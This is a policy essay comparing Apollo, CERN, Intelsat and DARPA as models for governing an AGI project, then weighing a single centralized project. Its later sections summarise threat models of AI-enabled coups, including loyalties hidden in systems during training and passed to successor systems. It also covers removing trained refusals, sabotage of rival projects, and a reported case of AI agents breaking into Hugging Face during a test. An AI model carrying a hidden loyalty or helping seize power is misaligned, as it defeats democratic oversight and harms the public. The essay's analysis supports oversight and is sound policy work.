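Congress has obtained documents of this kind before. In February 1967 a senator investigating the Apollo moon programme asked NASA, the civilian space agency, about a damaging report on one of its main contractors. NASA denied that the report existed but later gave it to congressional investigators. Some people prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model for AGI. Other candidates are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

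NASA, CERN and DARPA differ greatly in size. The NASA figures are from the peak of Apollo, and the CERN and DARPA figures are from the mid-2020s.

| Organisation | Money per year | Own staff | People elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | $5.9 billion (1966) | About 34,000 (1965) | About 377,000, mostly at contractors |
| CERN | About 1.2 billion Swiss francs from members | About 2,600 | More than 12,000 visiting researchers |
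| DARPA | About $4 billion | About 220 | Teams at companies and universities |

### Apollo's public money and private contractors

President Kennedy chose Apollo's goal when he asked Congress on 25 May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the moon and bringing him back by the end of the decade. Congress had created NASA three years earlier as a civilian agency and required it by law to provide for the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its work. The Pentagon kept military space projects, many of which were secret.

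Congress voted NASA's budget every year after public hearings, so any member could find out what the moon programme cost and propose to cut it. In 1973 NASA put the total at $25.4 billion. The Army had spent less than a tenth of that on the bomb, without adjusting for inflation, and had told seven congressional leaders what the money was for.

James Webb, NASA's administrator, answered to the president, and the Senate had confirmed him. Under Webb, George Mueller ran human spaceflight and Major General Samuel Phillips, who had managed the Minuteman missile for the Air Force, directed Apollo. Like the Manhattan Project, Apollo had a general in daily charge, but his superiors were civilians who had to defend Apollo in public each year.

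NASA set the specifications and inspected the work, while companies built nearly everything. North American Aviation made the command module, which carried the astronauts, and the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. Its Apollo contract was worth $2.8 billion, according to Time, and in one year the company ran $250 million over budget until NASA made it cut 3,000 jobs.

Both the president and Congress could stop Apollo, and between them they shortened it. Congress trimmed NASA's requests from the mid-1960s, and in 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings to save money.

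### The fire of 1967

On 27 January 1967 a fire in an Apollo command module killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal at Cape Kennedy. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the crew could not open the hatch in time.

Webb set up an inquiry, the Apollo 204 Review Board, on the day of the accident. NASA's official chronology, reproduced on the website Apollo Explorer, shows that he gave the first progress report to Congress and the press within a week. It also shows that the Houston space centre told its staff not to discuss the accident, even with friends and neighbours.

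Critics said that an agency could not investigate itself impartially, but the board's final report in April was hard on NASA. The board thought that a small fault in the equipment or wiring had probably started the fire, and doubted that anyone would ever identify it. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* quotes the board's finding that the organisations in charge of the test had "failed to identify it as being hazardous". As a result, the Cape had not taken its normal precautions for dangerous tests. The Apollo 204 Review Board argued in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that a quicker way out would not be enough, because a crew in space has nowhere to escape to.

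The congressional hearings revealed an earlier warning from NASA's own staff. In late 1965 Mueller had asked Phillips to find out why North American's work was late and over budget, and Phillips gave his highly critical notes to the company's president, Leland Atwood. After the fire, according to a document shown by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the ABC reporter Jules Bergman telephoned the staff director of the Senate space committee, off the record, and urged the committee to read the notes. Senator Walter Mondale then asked NASA about them, and the agency at first responded with a denial. According to NASA's *Phillips Report*, Webb had apparently not known that the notes existed.

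Webb repeatedly refused to discuss them in open session, according to Time's *Space*. He also had to correct his claim that North American, which won the contract, had been the first choice of NASA's 190-man selection board. Under questioning by Senator Margaret Chase Smith, he admitted that the board had preferred the Martin Company and that he and three assistants had overruled it. He said North American had more experience in space and had offered a much lower price.

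In January 1968, the Senate committee reported that years of safe tests with pure oxygen had led to "overconfidence and complacency". In the U.S. Senate's *NASA-Spacecraft Contractor Relations* (1968), the committee accepted that NASA need not publish every detail of its dealings with a company, but said that NASA should have told the committee about a problem this serious.

NASA redesigned the hatch, replaced much of the flammable material in the cabin and stopped filling it with pure oxygen on the launch pad. Congress created a permanent panel of outside experts to advise on safety. Astronauts flew again in October 1968, and two of them walked on the moon in July 1969.

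Openness did more good after the fire than before it. Congress could have asked about North American throughout 1966, but it did not know there was a problem. Members knew Apollo's cost from voting on the budget, but not that its director distrusted a main contractor. A similar AGI project would need a rule that serious internal warnings go to a committee of Congress at once. Even without such a rule, NASA handed over its report within months of the fire, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission hid the plutonium injections for decades.

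### Would an AGI Apollo start a race?

A president who promised AGI by a certain date would give rivals a reason to speed up and his own managers a reason to cut corners. Apollo offers some evidence of both. The Soviet leadership approved its own moon landing in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech. In *Murder on Pad 34*, a book about the Apollo 1 fire, Eric Bergaust accused NASA of putting speed above safety while denying that it was in a race. *Chariots for Apollo* calls such charges sensationalistic and cites evidence that schedules were only one factor, including Grissom's remark, shortly before he died in the fire, that the astronauts were in "a risky business".

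The race was also hard to leave. In September 1963 Kennedy suggested at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the moon together. Within months, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

Supporters of the Apollo model can reply that secrecy did not prevent a race over the bomb. Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project before most members of Congress learned of it from the newspapers. Supporters can also point out that a project can publish its accounts without publishing its designs. NASA published its budget and the causes of the Apollo 1 fire, but the government still controlled rocket technology that would have helped other countries build missiles. An AGI project could likewise publish its costs, its accidents and the names of the people in charge while keeping its model weights secret.

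Apollo is a good model for accountability but a weaker one for racing. The prize for reaching the moon first was mostly prestige, so the Soviet Union could lose without much harm. It dropped its landing programme in the 1970s and turned to space stations. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would find it much harder to accept coming second. Apollo had also met its goal once the astronauts got home, whereas whoever reached AGI first would probably go on to improve it.

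### One state, one vote at CERN

After the Second World War, European physicists were falling behind the Americans, and their countries could not easily afford the largest machines on their own. The French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a joint laboratory in a message to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reproduces the message. Governments signed CERN's founding treaty in July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. CERN's first large accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, started up in November 1959.

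CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971) puts a council in charge. Each member state sends up to two delegates and has one vote. A simple majority settles most questions, but approving the budget requires two-thirds of the states voting, and approving a new programme of research requires two-thirds of all member states.

CERN's member states pay roughly in proportion to national income but have equal votes, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Estonia. CERN had 25 members in 2025. In principle, 17 of them could approve a programme that the eight biggest contributors opposed, though a member can choose which programmes to join.

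CERN's council appoints a director-general for a fixed period by a two-thirds vote and can dismiss them by the same majority. The director-general runs the laboratory, reports to the council every year and may not take instructions from any government. The council publishes an annual report and audited accounts. Its delegates answer to the ministries that sent them, so taxpayers in member states can hold the director-general to account only indirectly.

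Under its treaty, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. However, a member government can withhold information if it thinks that sharing it would harm its security.

A single member state cannot stop CERN's work, but it can withdraw, effective at the end of the following financial year. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. The members can agree to dissolve CERN at any time, and they must do so if fewer than five remain.

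These rules suit a subject with few secrets and would be harder to apply to AGI. If a joint laboratory published its model weights, anyone could use them for any purpose. The laboratory also could not easily avoid military work, because a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker as much as a defender.

### Europe's plans for a CERN for AI

In July 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN", as quoted in The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024). That September, in *CERN for AI*, the Brussels think tank International Center for Future Generations called for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, mainly to secure enough computing power. Spread evenly, that would be eight or nine times CERN's own budget each year.

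The think tank, now called the Centre for Future Generations, followed in early 2025 with a detailed design, *Building CERN for AI*. The paper proposes an institution that would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, then build large systems with the methods that worked. The institution should eventually be able to work on the world's most advanced models. A board of member countries would have final control, and two independent expert boards would check whether the institution kept to its mission and how it scaled up and released its systems. The first members would be EU and EEA states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

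The Centre for Future Generations' proposal resembles CERN in who makes decisions but differs on secrecy. The Centre wants strong protection for model weights and different levels of security for different programmes. It also wants companies to help pay. It would prefer to set the project up as a joint undertaking, an EU body that can include private partners, because this could be done under the existing EU treaties.

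The Commission has not created anything on this scale. By December 2026 its plans consisted of several smaller schemes:

- RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, gives researchers access to AI tools. In October 2026 the Commission added a pledge scheme for companies and foundations. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral among the first to sign up. Mistral and CERN itself will build a large AI model for physics. Breizh-info's *Intelligence artificielle : l’Europe lance RAISE pour ne pas décrocher en science* (2026), an article on a partisan French news site, gives the starting sum as €107 million.
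- The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a competition to build a large open model in all 24 official EU languages. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won it in June, Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, reported.
- AI gigafactories are large computing centres for businesses, universities and public bodies. Up to seven will share as much as €10 billion, half of it from the EU and half from member states. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* says that the Commission expects to choose the projects by early 2027.

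The nearest thing to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the governments of Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the Commission, launched on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a laboratory that combines public computing power with private investment. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

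Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that seven European countries are forming a consortium, open to others, that will own a non-profit laboratory. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate the computing time. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The founders say they want open science and new companies, but they have not decided whether the laboratory will publish its models.

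The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. The Centre for Future Generations says OpenAI was already building clusters of more than 100,000 chips in early 2025. With that much computing time, EFAI could do useful research, especially on subjects that companies consider too far from a product, such as models of the physical world, but it could not compete to build AGI.

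The laboratory will run its first experiments nearly three years after von der Leyen's speech, with a small fraction of the money that the think tank thought necessary. Pataki and Reddel, two of the think tank's researchers, warn in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up will cost more the longer the EU waits. The Commission has meanwhile turned its attention to using AI. According to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), a blueprint that von der Leyen received on 30 November is meant to get AI into hospitals, factories and farms within months.

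The usual reply to complaints about slowness is that a few willing governments can start and let others join later, as EFAI is doing with seven countries instead of all 27 EU members. This makes agreement easier but leaves fewer countries to pay. Speed matters less if the laboratory is meant to study safety, since companies could adopt the methods it published. But CERN's treaty never stopped a country or company from building its own accelerator, and a CERN for AI that did not restrict frontier developers would give governments little control over AGI, however quickly they set it up.

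### Intelsat, where the largest user had the most votes

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, think that an international AGI project should copy Intelsat instead (*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites.

Intelsat allotted votes by each member's expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. Members invested on a similar basis. The United States had the most traffic and started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share could fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5 per cent. COMSAT, a private American company created by Congress, managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology.

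American control had a limit. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so to approve a budget, for example, the United States also needed some European support. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 per cent, which those three allies could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay a budget but not block it for ever.

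Intelsat took much less time to arrange than CERN. Congress passed the satellite law in August 1962, the allies signed an interim agreement in August 1964, and the first satellite went up in April 1965. Forethought credits the small number of negotiators and an agreement to leave the permanent rules until later. European governments accepted a weak position partly because they expected to bargain from a stronger one later. They did, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT.

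In January 2026 Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applied these ideas to AI in detail. There would be nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence, and the other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, matter to the supply of chips. The main terms are:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10 per cent, and other investors could buy the rest.
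- A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major ones, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
- Companies would develop the AI under contract, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.
- Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut them down.
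- If it proved technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

For a major decision, the United States would need the support of at least five of its eight partners. The nine founders together would hold 67 per cent, barely more than two-thirds, so they would have to be almost unanimous unless other members supported them. No partner or group of partners could pass anything against American wishes.

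The shutdown switches are the most original part of Forethought's plan. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Harris and Harris named anyone outside the United States who could halt the work, but under this plan the British prime minister could, at least in theory. The switches would also be the hardest part for an American president to accept, since any of eight allies could turn off the country's most valuable machines. They would help only as long as the United States, which would have soldiers and engineers on site, did not remove them.

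Forethought argues that Washington would have reason to join because the allies could share the cost, supply researchers and give American chip orders priority. The United States depends on its allies far more for AI than it did for satellites, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But this also gives the allies a reason to hold out for better terms. Intelsat's founders agreed quickly because the Europeans had no leverage. Because the allies have more leverage over AI, an AGI treaty might be fairer but take longer to agree.

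Forethought favours the plan only tentatively. It lists bureaucracy, bad decisions and too much power in one place as risks, and calls the paper a work in progress that its author does not plan to pursue.

### DARPA's managers and their freedom to cancel

President Eisenhower's administration founded DARPA as ARPA in February 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to keep other countries from surprising the United States with new technology. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972. It needs no treaty and has no laboratories. The defence secretary chooses its director without Senate confirmation, and Congress votes its budget every year.

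About 100 programme managers do most of the deciding. They come from universities, companies and the armed forces, usually for three to five years, and so have little reason to protect a project for the sake of their careers. A typical programme runs like this:

1. A manager proposes a specific goal to the director, such as a vehicle that can drive itself across a desert.
2. If the director agrees, the manager invites proposals and gives contracts to several competing teams.
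3. The teams have to meet targets at fixed stages. The manager can drop those that fall short and move the money.
4. At the end, a branch of the military or a company takes over whatever works, or the programme closes.

Operation Warp Speed also paid for several candidates at once, but the government bought the winners in bulk. DARPA usually stops at a demonstration and relies on someone else to buy the result. Much of its university research appears in ordinary journals, while some of its weapons work is so secret that only a few members of Congress know about it.

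Congress can stop a programme too. In 2003, after newspapers had alerted the public to it, Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA project to find terrorists by searching records of people's travel, purchases and communications. But parts of the work continued under other names in the intelligence agencies, where outsiders found it much harder to follow.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983 to 1993

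DARPA tried to speed up AI development in 1983, when it announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme to develop what it called machine intelligence. Japan had recently begun its own national effort to build intelligent computers, which made it easier to persuade Congress to fund the programme. DARPA spent over $1 billion on it, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal. The standard history is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

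The planners wanted to advance everything at once. Better chips would make faster computers possible. The computers would run programs that could see, understand speech and reason, and those programs would go into military machines. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* names the three applications that DARPA chose to interest the armed forces:

- a robotic vehicle for the Army;
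- a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, to advise fighter pilots in combat;
- battle management software for the Navy.

According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA chose these three projects partly for political reasons, because in 1980s Washington it had to show that most of its spending had clear, near-term value to the armed forces.

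The vehicle, the most visible test, followed about a kilometre of road at slow walking pace in 1985. It later went faster, but shadows and changes in the light could confuse it, and DARPA ended the project before the end of the decade. The pilot's associate worked in a flight simulator. The Navy did get planning software for its Pacific Fleet headquarters.

DARPA also bought specialised computers in bulk so that its AI researchers could afford them. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* calls the results much more mixed than those of an earlier DARPA scheme that made chips cheaper for researchers. Ordinary workstations soon did the same work for less money.

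In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut AI funding sharply because he doubted that the work was getting anywhere. The programme increasingly turned to building fast computers that divided a problem among many processors. It succeeded at that and helped advance speech recognition, but it never produced machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman conclude that the goal gave DARPA a focus but did not solve the problem of coordinating so many projects.

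*ARPA and SCI*, an online review of their book, suggests that Strategic Computing fell short because of obstacles that may have been insurmountable at the time, in which case better management could not have helped. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, observes that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. Berners-Lee was working at CERN, which made the web's software free for anyone to use in April 1993.

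Cancelling the vehicle and cutting the AI budget was reasonable, given what researchers could do at the time. DARPA had bet mostly on programs that followed rules written by human experts, whereas today's AI grew out of neural networks, which learn from examples and had only a small place in the programme. Because its managers could stop, the mistake cost about $1 billion over a decade instead of several times that. But nobody had to explain why machine intelligence had not arrived, because the computing goals gradually replaced that aim and no failure was as obvious as a missed moon landing would have been.

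### Paying without commanding

DARPA can stop funding a contractor's work, but it cannot make the contractor stop doing it. This mattered little in the 1980s, because university AI laboratories depended heavily on DARPA's money. Today its budget is about half of one per cent of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. If DARPA cancelled a contract with a frontier developer, the company could continue with its investors' money and keep what it had learned. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ended similarly, with the government able to stop using Claude but not to change it.

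Defenders of the DARPA model can answer that a small agency should pay for what companies neglect. DARPA could support methods for proving that AI-written software is safe, or chips that let one country check what another is training. Britain's version of the agency, ARIA, set aside £59 million for a programme on AI with safety guarantees. This work could strengthen any of the other models, because an international project would need ways to check that its members were keeping their promises. But another body would still need the power to carry out inspections using the tools the agency developed.

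The Centre for Future Generations tries to combine the two. Its proposed CERN for AI would have programme directors who pay outside teams, as DARPA's managers do, alongside permanent staff for work that needs tight security. The member countries would directly control what the permanent staff built, but they would find it much harder to close a laboratory full of their own employees than to let a contract run out.

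## The dispute over a single AGI project under one command

Some people want the American government to go beyond contracts and combine all frontier AI development in a single project, with no lawful competitors. Supporters expect it to protect model weights better, to be able to slow down when necessary, and to answer to elected officials instead of company boards. Opponents expect it to hold more power than Congress or the courts could check.

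Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the cases for and against centralising in more detail than most advocates do. Forethought thinks nobody should be confident either way, but its best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

### Whether a single project is inevitable

The debate would matter less if a state project were coming anyway, as Aschenbrenner forecast. Other technologies with military uses give some reason to doubt that forecast. Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, but the government mostly buys them from private firms and keeps only the last steps secret, such as a bomber's blueprints.

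Whether AI fits this pattern depends on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a weapon. If a model is a general-purpose input, like electric power, the Pentagon can guard its own data and tools and leave the model in private hands. But if a model can do military work as soon as its training ends, anyone who steals the weights has a weapon. For hacking, the gap already looks small, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

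Forethought rejects the argument that rising training costs will leave room for only one project, because a second developer has a reason to enter the market whenever total revenue is more than double the cost of training. If training costs $100 billion and customers spend $250 billion, two developers can take $125 billion each and cover their costs. This calculation is too simple, because competition would probably lower prices and total revenue, but American competition law also works against monopolies.

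Forethought is more worried that the first company to automate AI research could improve its systems so fast that nobody would catch up. It suggests rules for the leading company, such as requiring it to offer customers cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Effective computing power increases with better methods as well as more chips.

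A government that wanted a single project would also have to get the companies to join. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists unanswered research questions about this, including what rewards or penalties would persuade them and how the government could prohibit projects that stayed out.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes one possible method in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies, and he might use this power to give the project so many advanced chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalising the companies without taking their property. She notes that people dispute whether he could do this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

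### Protecting the weights

A single project would have fewer security systems to attack, perhaps fewer models to guard, and closer help from the intelligence agencies. The security argument is strongest if existing data centres cannot reach the necessary standard, as some teams told Harris and Harris, because the government could more easily pay for one new secure network than for one for each company.

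The best reply is that the government could protect several companies, or make strong security a condition of training large models. Forethought also points out that some security weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings. A project that merged three companies and then hired thousands more people would give spies more targets than the three companies had. It would probably also provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

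Forethought concludes that centralising AGI development would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have a strong motive to steal them. This is a problem for advocates, who usually justify the project by citing the threat from China. The Manhattan Project also failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies.

### Room to slow down

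Competing companies have a reason to cut corners on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in 2025, allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing without having to keep up with American rivals. It would also avoid the antitrust risk that companies take when they agree on common limits.

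Several developers may also take more risks in total than one would. If each attempt to train a much more capable model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, five separate attempts would have a combined chance of nearly 5 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the developers learn nothing from each other, but one that found convincing evidence of danger could warn the rest. Forethought adds that competition can also improve safety, because companies have a reason to examine their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation could prevent some of the corner-cutting, though Forethought admits that good regulation may be hard to achieve in such a new field.

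It is less clear whether one project could slow down without China overtaking it. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead, and pooling its chips would extend the lead to eighteen. The project could then stop for a year to study a worrying result and still be six months ahead. But if China pooled its own chips in response and cut the lead to nine months, the same pause would leave the United States three months behind. Bureaucracy, a loss of competing ideas, or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could also shrink the lead.

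Leaders who had persuaded Congress to pay for a race would find it politically hard to stop, even with a long lead. Work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany surrendered. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's risk-taking on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. She wants a separate office to judge how close China is to AGI, so that the people building the American system cannot exaggerate the threat.

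### Elected leaders or company heads

Nobody elected the heads of the AI companies. Adam Tooze, a contributing editor at the Financial Times, contrasts the scientists, soldiers and officials of the nuclear age with the businessmen who run AI and have enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and called for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of seeking regulation to protect their market position.

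This is a good argument for public control, but the government is less ready to take charge than it was in 1942. A column in Mint calls the two efforts polar opposites, because the government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. Today the companies have most of the expertise. Tooze notes that the Manhattan Project was a model of expert-led state industrial policy, and that the Trump administration strongly opposes the system of publicly funded university research that grew out of it. The AI companies first funded their work with their own cash but increasingly rely on Wall Street. An official who took charge of them would need their staff's knowledge and might need their investors' money.

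Giving the president sole control of AGI might be no safer than giving it to a chief executive, because its use would still depend on one person's judgement. Gibbons cites polling that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed limiting that authority for a first strike, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. Supporters of presidential control can reply that voters can remove a president, though secrecy would weaken that check.

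### Lost rivals and loyal machines

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would remove competing developers, the outsiders best able to check it. They have the expertise to recognise wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good systems to keep their customers, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself and leave everyone else far behind. The project would probably also grow closer to the White House, because officials can give much more attention to one project than to each of five.

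Supporters could propose a more limited project. Forethought itself suggests that it might only do the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with private companies to adapt and sell. The law could also bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But these limits would depend on policy, and Forethought asks what would make the project obey them once it had great power. Competition is harder to escape, because a company that stops selling its best models loses customers to its rivals.

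Power might become concentrated even without a single project, if one company pulled far enough ahead. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, accepts that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Forethought also published, describe three ways in which AI could help someone seize power without the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part:

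- The head of a government or company could deploy systems that are openly loyal to him or her.
- Someone could hide a loyalty in a system during training, and that system could pass it on to later ones that it helped to build.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

A single project makes a hidden loyalty in the system harder to discover, because few outside experts could test it. It also makes exclusive access easier to keep, because no competitor sells anything similar.

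The best reply is that AI could be a better safeguard than people if developers train it to refuse illegal orders, because nobody can threaten a model's family or promise it a promotion. Some of the rules that developers write for their models are absolute, such as never giving serious help with weapons of mass casualty, but others depend on good character, which a statute cannot easily define. LawAI, a legal research group, compares how the government might assess a system's character to a confirmation hearing, where senators look at a nominee's past conduct as a whole.

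However, whoever controls training can remove the refusals. Since the appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, a supplier that builds them in also risks losing government work.

### The race and the risk of sabotage

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. The usual reason is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, the losing side would face a threat to its survival and might attack before the winner finished. People who hurried to build a system that powerful would also be more likely to lose control of it. Even if they kept control, they could use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Doubts that superintelligence would be so powerful weaken the case for racing as well as the case against it.

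Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too. The table is a simplified ranking of one country's preferences, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so holding back is better if p is more than one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, where winning the race is the best outcome, the 4 and the 3 swap places and racing is better whatever the rival does.

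The argument therefore depends partly on whether governments would prefer a shared halt to winning. A government that was sure it could control superintelligence might well prefer to win. The argument also depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing, since that raises p. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that checking is harder for AI than for nuclear material, because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical trace in a data centre.

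She wants one of the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on the problem. It might develop chips that need a licence to run, or that refuse to carry out forbidden computations. One proposal estimated that prototypes of chips that refuse would take about 18 months, while RAND thought it might take several years to develop and deploy such controls. There is a precedent for cooperation between rivals. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure each other's underground nuclear explosions.

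In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would act without waiting for a treaty and sabotage any state making an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival would start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and might eventually attack the data centres.

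The threat of sabotage can deter a project only if the rival can tell how advanced the project is and reach its machines in time. The United States could make this harder by defending its sites and spreading them out. China might feel just as threatened by a private company that was close to superintelligence, so the risk of sabotage is a stronger argument against an open race for dominance than against central control. But a state project announced as a race would invite sabotage, because it would leave no doubt about the government's intentions. Hastings-Woodhouse advises the project to prepare for threats of attack from a nuclear-armed rival.

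### Proposed safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a single project is desirable, but proposes detailed rules for one. The most important is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to block training runs. The president would appoint its members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The nuclear board has up to five members, at most three of them from one party, and by law they must be respected experts on nuclear safety. The Energy Department can reject its recommendations, but the AGI board's decisions would be binding.

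The technical staff would have to convince the board that a system was safe before training it, after the main stage of training, before using it inside the project, and before giving it access to more computers or data. Each step would require more than a simple majority. Nobody yet knows how to show that systems far more capable than today's are safe, so Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the rule would probably force the project to pause.

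Under her rules, any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run at once by contacting one designated colleague. She borrows this idea partly from Toyota, whose assembly workers can halt the production line. A saboteur could abuse the right only briefly, because managers would have to approve any pause longer than about an hour. Still longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, up to the board.

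Staff who disagreed with a decision could take the dispute to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power stations, has a similar procedure. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger may be hard to prove in the case of an AI system. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

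These rules deal mainly with accidents. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe but would stay out of decisions about how the government used it. A system that did exactly what its commander wanted could therefore pass every test, however the commander used it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans in case people inside the project attempt a coup, but her paper otherwise mostly leaves out the problem of concentrated power.

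Other safeguards are better suited to that problem:

- Confirmation of leaders. The Senate would vote once on the director, as Aschenbrenner suggests.
- Inspectors. An inspector general can demand an agency's records and receive complaints from its staff. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special one for the AGI project, like the one that monitored reconstruction in Afghanistan. The weakness is that presidents can get rid of inspectors. According to Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?*, Trump unlawfully fired 17 of them almost as soon as his second term began. GAO already works for Congress, but it probably lacks the technical expertise for this job.
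- A standing committee of Congress. A select committee on AGI is one of the few specific policies that AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* recommends without reservation. It could have the time and staff that the seven leaders briefed in 1944 lacked, but like the Joint Committee of 1946 it might keep most of what it learned to itself.
- Several keyholders. Nobody could use the system unless a number of people agreed. A president who chose all of them could choose loyal ones, so some would have to come from outside the executive branch. The arrangement could also delay the response to a real emergency.
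- Allied consent. Forethought thinks that countries in a joint project would probably insist on checks and balances, because each would fear losing power to the others. But Britain's consent under the Quebec Agreement was little more than a formality, and allies would have less reason to object to an order that affected only Americans.

### One order under three designs

Suppose an AGI project has a new system that can break into almost any phone. Four months before an election, the president orders the project to search the messages of 300 opposition politicians, journalists and campaign donors for anything damaging. No judge has issued a warrant. In the order, the president calls the targets suspected foreign agents.

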